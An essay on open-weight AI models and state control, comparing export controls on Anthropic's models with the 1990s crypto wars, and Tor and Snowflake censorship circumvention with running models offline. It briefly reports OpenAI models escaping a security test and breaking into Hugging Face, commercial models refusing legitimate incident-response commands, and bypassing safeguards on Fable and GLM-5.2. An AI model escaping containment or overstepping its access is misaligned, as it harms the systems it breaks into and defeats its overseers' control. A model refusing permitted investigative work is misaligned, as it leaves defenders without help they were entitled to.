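An activist can run a model on her own computer only if somebody has published its weights. In the 1990s, American export controls kept weak encryption in ordinary products for years, though the United States eventually gave up trying to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Supporters of open models often cite that outcome to argue that no government could prevent the publication of weights for long. Leading AI models are easier to control than encryption was, because only a few companies can build them. But a government can't recall weights that a company has already published, or stop companies in other countries from publishing theirs.

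### A munition on a bulletin board

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) largely controlled American cryptography, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts. The government classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use whatever encryption they liked within the country, so export licensing was the government's one meaningful way to slow the technology's spread, according to BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy*.

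Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, showed that government licensing could do little to stop free software from spreading. In June 1991 he gave some friends a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email. They put it on bulletin boards, the dial-up forums of the time, and it soon reached other countries. Zimmermann was then under criminal investigation for three years, according to Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world had copies, which a conviction would not have removed.

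The export rules also treated software and books differently. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a printed book. Two years later, PGP's developers printed a new version in a set of books with more than 6,000 pages and sent them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program. Nobody could do this with a large model such as DeepSeek's V3, whose parameters would fill about 134 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page. But the whole file fits on a drive the size of a phone, so someone could smuggle it out without printing it.

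### Bernstein and Junger

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it. In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled two to one in his favour. In the majority opinion, Judge Betty Fletcher found that the rules required scientists to get permission before publishing, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. She held that this was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before anyone has heard it, which American courts rarely allow. Judge Myron Bright joined her because programmers use source code to communicate with one another, but Internet Library notes that he also saw merit in the dissent.

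Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export it electronically, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). That April the court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that national security can outweigh protected speech, as Linux Today's *Source Code is Protected under the First Amendment* reported.

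Campaigners sum up these two cases as "code is speech", but neither produced a final ruling against the controls. The White House announced in September 1999 that it would relax the rules. Two weeks later, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The new rules took effect in January 2000, before any rehearing. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court because of the same changes. The government had given up most of the power it was defending, and no higher court ever decided whether it could have kept that power.

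### What the delay achieved

While the lawyers argued, export controls shaped the software most people used. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, released a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for export. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break one in eight days, and an intelligence agency could presumably have done it much faster.

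Netscape could not really keep the strong version inside the United States, because anyone could download the browser, according to a history published by Packt. But most people abroad took the version they were offered. The controls worked much like the friction Roberts described in Chinese censorship. They hardly hindered people who looked for something better, but they affected everyone else, which is useful to an agency that wants to read messages in bulk. The controls therefore worked on ordinary users, at least for most of the 1990s, despite the usual lesson that controls always fail. They did fail with Zimmermann's users, who included many of the people the government most wanted to watch.

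This delay lost American companies sales. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The delay also put the public at risk years later. In 2015, researchers found that many websites, including the NSA's, still supported the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. Breaking such a key then cost about $100 in rented computing.

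The government had also tried to let people use strong encryption while keeping police access. The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the police access and still encrypt their calls. Few people wanted the chip, since they could get encryption without police access elsewhere, and the government abandoned it.

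The rules of January 2000 let companies export consumer products with keys of any length after a technical review, and let programmers publish encryption source code if they notified the government. Foreign competition, industry lobbying and the court cases had all put pressure on the government to loosen its controls, and it's hard to say which mattered most.

Since then, governments have concentrated on getting access to encrypted data. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to let it reach encrypted backups, and in February Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers instead of complying. American officials announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but a narrower order covering only British users reportedly followed. At the start of 2026, Apple still wasn't offering the feature in Britain. By then, European Union governments had agreed on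 a draft law against child abuse material that would leave message scanning voluntary, but they still had to negotiate it with the European Parliament. Britain got as far as it did because millions of people depended on one company for the feature, whereas Zimmermann's friends had distributed his software without relying on a company that a government could order to comply.

### More to control before release

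Activists printed the RSA algorithm on T-shirts, according to Corgea. A good programmer could write a strong cipher from a published paper, so to stop strong encryption from spreading, the government would have had to control the idea. By contrast, a paper that describes how to train a leading AI model is far less useful without thousands of specialised chips, the data, and staff who have done it before. A government can restrict the chips or pressure the company at any point before the company uploads the weights.

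The Biden administration tried to control both chips and weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to require export licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because officials reasoned that no adversary would bother to steal an inferior model. Each better open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. But on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

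Exempting published weights was a policy choice. Export law generally doesn't restrict published software, but in the 1990s the government excluded encryption from that exemption, so Junger needed a licence to put code on a website. A future administration could exclude weights in the same way.

Chip controls are also leaky. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes reports of widespread smuggling, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets for China. It adds that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms, so they depend less on computing power. Both points suggest that government control weakens over time, though training a leading model is still far beyond the reach of a programmer like Zimmermann.

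### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

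Lutnick did not say what had prompted the order. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks, and the dispute was about whether someone had bypassed that block. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares two accounts of what happened. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

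The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), credited Anthropic with committing to work with officials on release standards. A letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, and users began to regain access the next day. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

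The order rested on a doubtful reading of the word "export". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that using software on someone else's server is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Fable's users never see its weights or code. Commerce might reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, but the essay answers that people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still don't treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

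Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the company regained access to the model before any court ruled on whether the order was legal. The Bernstein and Junger cases had ended in much the same way.

### Was this another crypto war?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein's case, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same free speech concerns as restricting encryption did. It also argues that the order kept good tools from people who repair software while attackers could use models nearly as capable. Coin Center, which lobbies for cryptocurrency, prefers the comparison with Clipper. Its *America Should Out-Open China* argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to use a chip with police access, so a weakened tool would have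 handicapped only people who obeyed the rules.

Coin Center cites a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. When Hugging Face's staff investigated, the commercial models they tried first refused to process the commands used in the attack. They finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and running it on their own machines also kept stolen passwords away from outside companies. Commercial developers could reduce such refusals by giving known investigators a less restricted model, but the investigators would still have had to ask permission during the emergency.

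The comparison with the 1990s is less useful for showing what a government can do. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that the encryption suits left no doubt that export law reaches intangible code, and that only applying it to a service was new. The unfinished cases left the law less settled than he suggests, but he is right that the government never lost the power. Unlike PGP, Fable existed only in copies that Anthropic controlled, so the company was able to switch it off within hours.

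The episode is thus good evidence for having an open-weight model as insurance. An organisation in Nairobi that relied on Fable lost access overnight, while one that had downloaded a model kept it. But the episode also suggests that Washington could stop an American company from releasing weights. A company that withdraws its best product because of a government letter would probably also obey a letter telling it not to release weights. Sometimes a request is enough. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another American developer released new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to.

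A control on weights would also avoid the problem of what counts as an "export". Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. The government's difficulty would be the First Amendment.

### Are weights speech?

No court appears to have ruled on whether publishing a model's weights is speech, and neither EFF nor the Harvard Law Review essay cites such a ruling. Judge Bright protected Snuffle because programmers use source code to talk to one another. That reason does not obviously apply to weights, which nobody writes line by line or can read. Weights are more like the compiled program a computer runs than the source code its programmers wrote.

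In Junger v. Daley, the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. Researchers likewise exchange model weights, examine them and publish what they learn. If a court accepted that weights are also speech, the government could still argue that national security comes first, as the Junger judges allowed. It would have a stronger case for restricting a model that could help someone attack a power grid than it had for restricting an email encryption program.

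Sanctions law gives the US government no easy way to block an open model. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that the law exempts "informational materials", and that courts relied on this exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Putting a foreign developer on the Entity List, which limits what Americans may supply to it, would not stop people in the United States from downloading its model. Stout concludes that restrictions on services and transactions are more likely to survive in court than a ban on a free file.

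### How long can a company hold something back?

Anthropic had begun restricting access before the government intervened. In April 2026 it announced an earlier version of Mythos that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix flaws first. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, achieved comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. They ran several at once, so that many weaker models could together search as much as one strong model. R Street concludes that restricting the model did not restrict the capability. Yet the firms had an easier task, because Mythos had already shown that these programs contained serious flaws.

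Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the release the market's reply and say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai may well have timed or advertised the release in response to the letter, but it couldn't have trained the model overnight. The capability therefore existed before the letter, though the letter did bring Z.ai customers. According to R Street, security researchers soon found that GLM-5.2 came close to leading American models on tests of finding vulnerabilities, and users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how to remove its safeguards.

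A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Stout reports that even sceptics rated it about equal to the best models available to the public in early 2026, which implies a lag of roughly half a year. Companies' unreleased models are further ahead.

Holding back a model therefore seems to delay the spread of its capabilities by months, whereas the encryption controls delayed the spread of encryption by most of a decade. A delay of months can still be valuable. For example, a software company that learns of a flaw in April can release a fix before October, when attackers get an open model capable of finding it. The delay is much less useful if the aim is to keep a capability from a rival state permanently. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* similarly argues that export controls in general can delay a competitor but no longer decide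 who leads.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

The lag may be short partly because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a closed model's answers. The rival can do this without seeing the closed model's internal probabilities, though it still needs chips and a capable model to start from. In June 2026 Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had distilled its Claude models using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale, partly on American chips accessed through Thailand.

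The dates weaken part of this accusation. Fable launched shortly before 12 June and was then unavailable until 1 July, and K3 came out on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had only a few weeks to gather Fable's answers and train on them. That training might have improved a nearly finished model, but most of K3's ability probably came from elsewhere, possibly including earlier Claude models. Stout cites an older complaint from Anthropic that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, had harvested more than 16 million exchanges.

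If distillation does account for much of the progress, a ban on publishing American weights would not address the cause, because the models being distilled were closed. Stout wants the owners of those models to police their own services, since they can see who opens accounts, how customers pay and what patterns the questions follow. The Atlantic Council doubts this is enough while Chinese companies can buy access through subsidiaries in Singapore, and it wants sellers to find out who really owns their customers. But stricter identity checks that expose a false account set up for Alibaba could also shut out a dissident who can't safely give her name.

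### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Hoefer describes two ways a government could decide which models to control. It could look at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Anthropic defended Fable this way when it said other models could find the same flaws. The government could instead control any model that has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Hoefer thinks the second method is easier to administer, because officials don't have to know what every other model can do, but it would cover almost every leading model.

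His best argument for acting early is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The government could correct a mistaken order against Fable in 18 days, with some harm to Anthropic and its customers, but nobody could undo the mistaken release of a dangerous model's weights. PGP couldn't be recalled either, although a sound cipher is safer to publish than a dangerous model.

Marginal risk also changes with time. A company adds a lot to what people can do if it publishes a model far ahead of every open rival, but very little if it waits until three Chinese models match it. At that point, an American ban would mostly determine whose model people download. The strongest case for control therefore covers only a model that is clearly ahead of the open ones and has an ability that could do serious damage in the months before somebody else publishes an equal.

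## Can a state block a downloaded model as it blocks Tor?

Once a company has published a model, a government in another country can still try to keep its citizens from using it, as several governments do with Tor. They can block Tor because every use requires a connection through equipment they control. A model needs such a connection only once, for the download. A government that misses the download has to search people's devices for the file, which is slower and more intrusive. This advantage applies mainly to small models, because few people own a computer that can run the largest ones.

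### Three relays

When someone visits a website directly, her internet provider can see which site she is visiting, and the site receives her internet address. A VPN hides the site from the provider, but the company that runs the VPN can see both the site and her address. Tor divides this information among three relays, which are computers run by volunteers. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson described the design in *Tor* (2004).

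The user's software downloads a signed list of relays and chooses three. It agrees on a secret key with the first relay, then connects through the first to the second and through the second to the third, agreeing on a new key with each. It wraps each request in three layers of encryption, one for each key. The first relay removes the outer layer, which reveals only where to send the request next. The middle relay removes the second layer and passes the request to the last relay, which removes the final layer and contacts the website. The reply returns along the same path. Each relay adds a layer of encryption, and the user's software removes all three.

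In a Tor circuit, the first relay has the user's address, the last has the website's, and the middle one has only the addresses of the other two relays. No single relay has both the user's address and the website's, so police who seize one can't connect the user to the site. The relays also delete their keys after use, so police who record traffic and seize all three relays a month later can't decrypt it.

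Someone who watches both ends of the path can still link them without decrypting anything. Suppose a woman in Tehran uploads a large video through Tor at 9.14 p.m. Her provider's records show a burst of data entering Tor at that time, and an observer near the video site sees a burst of about the same size come out a few seconds later. If this happens several times, someone with both sets of data can be fairly sure that she is the uploader. Some older anonymous email systems prevented such matching by delaying messages and changing their order, but those delays would make web browsing too slow. Tor's designers chose speed and acknowledged that they had not solved the problem. An Iranian agency can watch the user's end for everyone in the country, but the site's end is usually abroad and harder to watch, unless the user is visiting an Iranian site.

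### Hiding among other users

Tor doesn't hide that someone is using it. In December 2013, a Harvard student who wanted to avoid an exam emailed bomb threats through Tor. The emails didn't identify him, but the university's records showed that he had connected to Tor from its wireless network shortly before they arrived. He confessed when the FBI questioned him.

If hundreds of students had been using Tor that morning, the FBI would have learned much less from the records. Dingledine and colleagues wrote that anonymity systems "hide users among users", so they regarded ease of use as a security requirement. A tool that only experts can manage will have few users, and each of them will stand out. The US Naval Research Laboratory, where Syverson worked, had a similar problem, because anyone on a network that carried only naval traffic would have been identifiable as navy. A dissident needs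 to share Tor with people who want to avoid advertisers or read about an illness, and even criminals add to the crowd.

In 2004 Tor had 32 relays on two continents. The Tor Project's *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026) reports that an average of more than four million people were using the network at any given moment between January and September 2026. That number overstates how well other users hide a dissident where she lives. If she is the only Tor user in her town, the local police can single her out, however many people use it elsewhere.

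### Bridges, probes and snowflakes

Tor publishes a list of its relays, so censors can block every address on it. China did this in September 2009, shortly before the sixtieth anniversary of the People's Republic. Tor's developers turned to bridges, which are entry points they leave off the public list and give out a few at a time. A censor can pose as an ordinary user to collect bridges, but this takes much longer than copying the public list.

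By about 2011 China had a faster method, called active probing. When the firewall detected a connection to a server abroad that looked like Tor traffic, a computer in China contacted the same server and tried to start a Tor session. If the server responded as a bridge would, the firewall blocked it. One person's connection could therefore get a bridge blocked for everyone else who relied on it.

Tor's developers responded with a disguise called obfs4. It scrambles the connection from the first byte so that it doesn't resemble any known type of traffic. The user's software also has to prove that it holds a secret issued with the bridge's address, and a probe without the secret gets no reply. But traffic that doesn't resemble any known type is unusual, and in November 2021 China began blocking some connections because their contents looked too random.

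Other disguises imitate something common. WebTunnel makes a connection to a bridge look like a visit to an ordinary website. The Tor Project made it more widely available in 2025, according to its *Staying ahead of censors in 2025*. Snowflake imitates a video call. *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Volunteers in uncensored countries install a browser extension that turns their computer into a temporary proxy, a machine that passes on someone else's traffic. A central server, the broker, matches each user with a volunteer. The two computers connect through WebRTC, the technology browsers use for video calls, and the volunteer's computer passes the encrypted traffic to Tor. When the volunteer closes her browser, the user's software finds another proxy and continues where it stopped.

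Snowflake had about 140,000 proxy addresses a day when there were about 1,900 traditional bridges. Half of the addresses changed within about 20 hours, so a censor's list of them would soon be out of date. Snowflake also needs no secret, unlike obfs4. A censor can download the program, use it and study everything it does, and should still be unable to block Snowflake without blocking other people's video calls. The developers concede that any government willing to entirely block WebRTC, which those calls use, can block Snowflake.

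In practice, censors have found easier ways to block Snowflake because it imitated ordinary traffic imperfectly. On 1 December 2021, some Russian providers began blocking it by looking for an entry in its opening messages that ordinary browsers left out. The developers needed a few weeks to remove the entry. Snowflake's users in Russia still rose from about 400 to over 4,000 by the end of the month, because Russia had blocked most other routes into Tor at the same time. In Iran, the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in September 2022 led to new blocking that stopped many other tools from working. Iranians went from 1 per cent of Snowflake's users to 67 per cent in four days. Two weeks later most of them were gone, because Iran had started to block connections by their fingerprint, the settings a program announces when it opens an encrypted connection. The developers had already written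 code to disguise Snowflake's fingerprint but had not switched it on.

Russia used fingerprints against Snowflake again in 2026. According to a report summarised by Lantern, which makes another circumvention tool, almost all test connections succeeded until 29 March, and nearly all connections through standard proxies failed the next day. On 16 April the Tor Project (2026) told volunteers that it had changed the standalone proxy program so that the program's fingerprint would vary. Proxies running in a browser had not been affected, presumably because they had genuine browser fingerprints.

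So far, the developers have usually repaired such damage within weeks or months. That may be soon enough for someone reading foreign news, but not for someone who needs to send a video during a protest. The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали массово блокировать VPN у россиян с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that Russia's digital ministry has proposed using AI to make VPN blocking 95 per cent effective. The plan may achieve less than the ministry expects, because developers of circumvention tools can also use AI to find their own mistakes before a censor does.

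### Collateral freedom

Activists use the term "collateral freedom" for hiding a tool inside a service that is too important for a government to block. The tactic is a technical version of Zuckerman's cute cat theory. In April 2018 Russia tried to stop the messenger Telegram by blocking millions of internet addresses that belonged to Amazon and Google. The blocks disrupted unrelated Russian businesses, while Telegram remained available to most of its users. The government lifted its ban in 2020.

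The best-known method of this kind was domain fronting. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a large cloud company, it sends the website's name twice, once outside the encryption, where a censor can read it, and once inside. The two names normally match. In domain fronting, a circumvention tool puts a popular website's name on the outside and its own server's name on the inside. The censor sees a visit to the popular website, but the cloud company's computers deliver the request to the tool's server.

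Domain fronting worked only as long as the cloud companies allowed it. Google and Amazon both ended it in April 2018, and Amazon threatened to close the account of Signal, which had been using it in several Middle Eastern countries. The companies acted partly because spies and criminals had also used domain fronting to disguise their traffic, and because the other customers, whose websites served as cover, had never agreed to risk being blocked.

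Snowflake kept using domain fronting at a smaller company, but only to send the broker a short request for a proxy. On 1 March 2024 that company stopped supporting domain fronting too, and Bocovich and colleagues reported that the number of Snowflake users immediately fell by about 30 per cent, although no censor had intervened. A tool that hides its traffic behind a company's service depends on that company's willingness to allow it, much as a user of a closed model depends on the company that provides it.

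Governments can also limit the disruption that blocking causes to services they want to keep online. Russia's digital ministry has told hosting companies to move the websites on its "white list" of approved services to separate groups of internet addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). In 2018 Telegram's addresses were mixed in with those of shops and banks, so blocking it risked disrupting them too. If approved services have separate addresses, a censor can block all the others without affecting those services.

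### Blocking in Russia, Iran and China

Russia had blocked 469 VPN services by February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Its earlier report, *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025), found that experienced users kept several VPNs in case the government blocked one, and that on some days none of them might work. But blocked sites sometimes reappear because the filtering equipment can't always handle the volume of traffic, according to a telecoms source cited in Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026).

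Russian authorities also switch off connections. A VPN provider recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October (Pedler, 2026, *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*). The disruptions mostly affected mobile internet and lasted from a few hours to three days.

Many people in Iran use tools to get past internet blocks. During a shutdown in June 2025, one such tool, Psiphon, still had 1.5 million simultaneous users there, which a study summarised by Lantern put at about a third of its normal number. That implies about 4.5 million users in normal times, more than Tor has worldwide. Psiphon gets people past blocks but doesn't offer Tor's anonymity, so most Iranians who use these tools seem to care more about access than anonymity.

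China relies more on keeping demand low. Snowflake had at most a few thousand Chinese users up to mid-2023, and the government made little sustained effort to block it. In Chen and Yang's study, students given free access to foreign news mostly ignored it, which suggests why the government might not need to block Snowflake.

### Eighty-eight days without a network

All of these disguises need some connection that the government has left open. Internet traffic from Iran fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level on the morning of 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began attacking the country, according to Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, counts 88 days before the government began to restore access on 26 May. This was Iran's second nationwide shutdown of the year.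 The first lasted about two and a half weeks in January, during mass protests.

Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), which raises money for one of Snowflake's servers, reported that the number of Snowflake users fell abruptly when the shutdown began. Nobody had to detect Snowflake, because it makes forbidden traffic look like a video call, and that is useless when people can't make video calls abroad either. Snowflake use had surged as soon as Iranians could connect again after the January shutdown.

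Iran cut off traffic without disconnecting its cables. Its main internet addresses stayed visible to the rest of the world, so Cloudflare infers that the authorities used filtering or a white list. IT Brief New Zealand adds that selected people had "white SIM cards", which let them reach approved sites. The government had also spent years building a domestic network of websites and services. In the 2019 shutdown, its crude methods did enormous collateral damage. Filterwatch (2025), a group that monitors Iranian censorship, reports that by June 2025 the government could cut traffic with the outside world by about 90 per cent without fully halting domestic services. Psiphon kept a third of its users in June 2025, but a tool has far less connectivity to use when a shutdown leaves less than 1 per cent of the traffic.

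Such a long shutdown is unusual, but short ones have become routine. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since it began counting in 2016, according to Lantern. Sudan imposed ten in eleven days in April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours, to stop students from cheating in exams.

### What still works offline

An Iranian who had downloaded a model before 28 February could have used it on all 88 days, as long as she had electricity. She could have translated a leaflet, asked about a medicine or drafted a complaint about a relative's arrest. The firewall would have had no traffic to inspect, so better filters could not have stopped her, and she would not have needed to hide among other people's traffic.

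She could not have found out where the bombs were falling, or sent the leaflet to anybody. People often miss contact with others first. A man in Russia's Vologda region told Pedler that the restrictions had forced him to change the name of his Wi-Fi network just to communicate with his mother. He already knew what he wanted to tell her, and a chatbot would not have helped him send it.

Tor and a local model therefore do different jobs, and neither can replace the other. Open weights might even make shutdowns easier for a government to bear. It could run a published model on its domestic network, so that businesses and students still had a useful chatbot when they couldn't reach foreign services. The operator could read their questions, even though the weights would be the same ones the dissident has on her laptop.

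### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer normally has to hold all of its weights in memory. The calculation is simple, because there are eight bits in a byte:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB). A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at the same precision. The conversation and the computer's other programs also take up some memory.

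| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What could run the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop or a recent high-end phone |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | An expensive laptop or a powerful desktop |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | about 336 GB | A server, or a very costly workstation |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A large server |

Quantization produces the savings between the second and third columns, but it usually lowers quality somewhat. A mixture of experts, such as DeepSeek's V3, the 671-billion-parameter model in the table, mainly saves computation. It still has to keep all its parameters in memory because it may use any of them for the next word. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of local AI, describes programs that keep part of a large model in cheaper ordinary memory and the rest in a graphics processor. This lets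 a home computer run bigger models, though more slowly.

The review also says that models people can run locally are only a few months behind the best closed ones. That gap seems too short for an ordinary laptop, since by Stanley's account laptops took more than a year and a half to catch up with GPT-4. The open-weight models closest to the leading closed ones tend to be large, such as DeepSeek's R1, which the review itself says has to run on several servers.

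A university, a company or a well-funded human rights group abroad can afford the servers that large models need, but a student in Isfahan has to rent one or use somebody else's. If the server is in another country, her government can block her connection to it in all the ways it blocks Tor. If it is in Iran, her government can give orders to the company that owns it. People living under an autocrat can avoid this problem only by using models small enough to run on their own devices.

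### Where a state can still intervene

A state can stop someone most easily at the download. Hugging Face, a platform that offered more than 1.9 million models by August 2025, can be blocked like any other website. China has blocked it since 2023, while allowing Chinese sites to offer models. A model's size also matters. In March 2024, Tor's Snowflake system carried about 29 terabytes a day for an average of 35,000 people at a time, or roughly 0.8 GB per person per day. A 4 GB model equals about five days of traffic for one such connection, and a 500 GB model about twenty months.

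But not everyone has to download the file. For years, people in Cuba have passed around hard drives holding a weekly collection of about a terabyte of films, programmes and software. A model can spread this way too, so one download could supply a whole town, whereas each Tor user needs their own working connection. Removing a file from its original site does little to stop it spreading once others have copies. Hugging Face took down a model that its maker had trained on hateful posts from the forum 4chan, but according to *AI Goes Off the Grid*, people could still download it elsewhere.

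Most people also need an app to run a model, especially on a phone, and governments now pressure app stores to remove apps. Apple removed 2,045 apps worldwide in 2025 at governments' request. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, up from 171 the year before, and China for 196, according to Lantern. TechRadar reports that Russian officials have also sent removal requests to Samsung's store and to F-Droid, a small store for free software. Removals matter most to iPhone owners, who in most countries can install apps only through Apple. Someone with an ordinary computer can get the software from many other places.

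Governments can also control hardware. They can't easily ban laptops, which people need for work, but far fewer people buy the specialised processors that run the largest models. A state could require those buyers to register or get a licence, and exporting countries can refuse to sell the chips. These controls would mostly affect organisations, since few individuals could afford the hardware.

Searching people's devices would be more effective against small models. In 2017 police in Xinjiang, in western China, ordered residents to install an app called JingWang, which compared the files on their phones with a list of forbidden ones. Russia promotes a state-backed messenger called MAX, which had 77.5 million monthly users by February 2026. Some Russians told Human Rights Watch that they couldn't use the government's online services without it. Experts said the app might have been checking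 whether phones were connected to a VPN, which MAX denied. A government that can make people install an app could also have it look for model files, but only on the devices where people installed it.

A government that fails to block someone's first download of a model can try again when they want a newer one. The old copy keeps working without updates, unlike a circumvention tool whose disguise a censor has learned to recognise, but it gradually becomes out of date. A government that makes each download difficult could leave most people with models that are several years old, even if it never removes a model from anyone's laptop.

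Finally, police can use the file as evidence. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, not private use of a model, but police don't need a law against models if they can punish people for what they do with them. Russia already fines people for searching for "extremist" material online, according to Human Rights Watch. An officer who unlocks a laptop may find months of saved conversations, which reveal more than a record that its owner once connected to Tor.

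The model itself looks less suspicious if many other people have it. A version that exiles have retrained to discuss forbidden subjects would be more useful to a dissident than a popular model, but far more dangerous to own, because few people other than dissidents would have a reason to keep it.

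## Who bears the harm of tools built for dissidents?

A dissident is safer when many people use the same tool, but some of those people will use it to hurt others. Eric Jardine, then a researcher at the Canadian think tank CIGI, described the problem in *The Dark Web Dilemma* (2015). Tor lets people in repressive states read and write what their governments forbid, but it also hides the people who run drug markets and child abuse sites. Jardine thought closing the network would probably fail and would hurt the people who need it most. He wanted police, especially in democracies, to investigate crimes inside Tor as they would anywhere else. The FBI did this in early 2015, when it seized a child abuse site called Playpen and kept it running for about two weeks to identify visitors, which led to hundreds of arrests.

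Jardine and two colleagues later tried to find out how many people use Tor for each purpose. Knowing this would make the dilemma easier to resolve.

### Counting visits to onion services

Most people use Tor to reach ordinary websites. Some also visit onion services, which are sites that connect through Tor themselves. This hides the server's location from visitors and makes the server harder for police to seize, which is useful to both the owner of an illegal market and a newspaper that wants sources to send it documents safely.

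*The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately* (2020), published in the journal *PNAS*, uses data that Jardine, Andrew Lindner and Gareth Owenson collected from about 1 per cent of Tor's entry relays during most of 2019. They could tell users' countries from their internet addresses. Visiting an onion service takes extra steps, such as arranging a meeting point with the site inside Tor, which produce a recognisable pattern of traffic. The researchers could therefore distinguish visits to onion services from ordinary browsing without knowing which sites people had opened.

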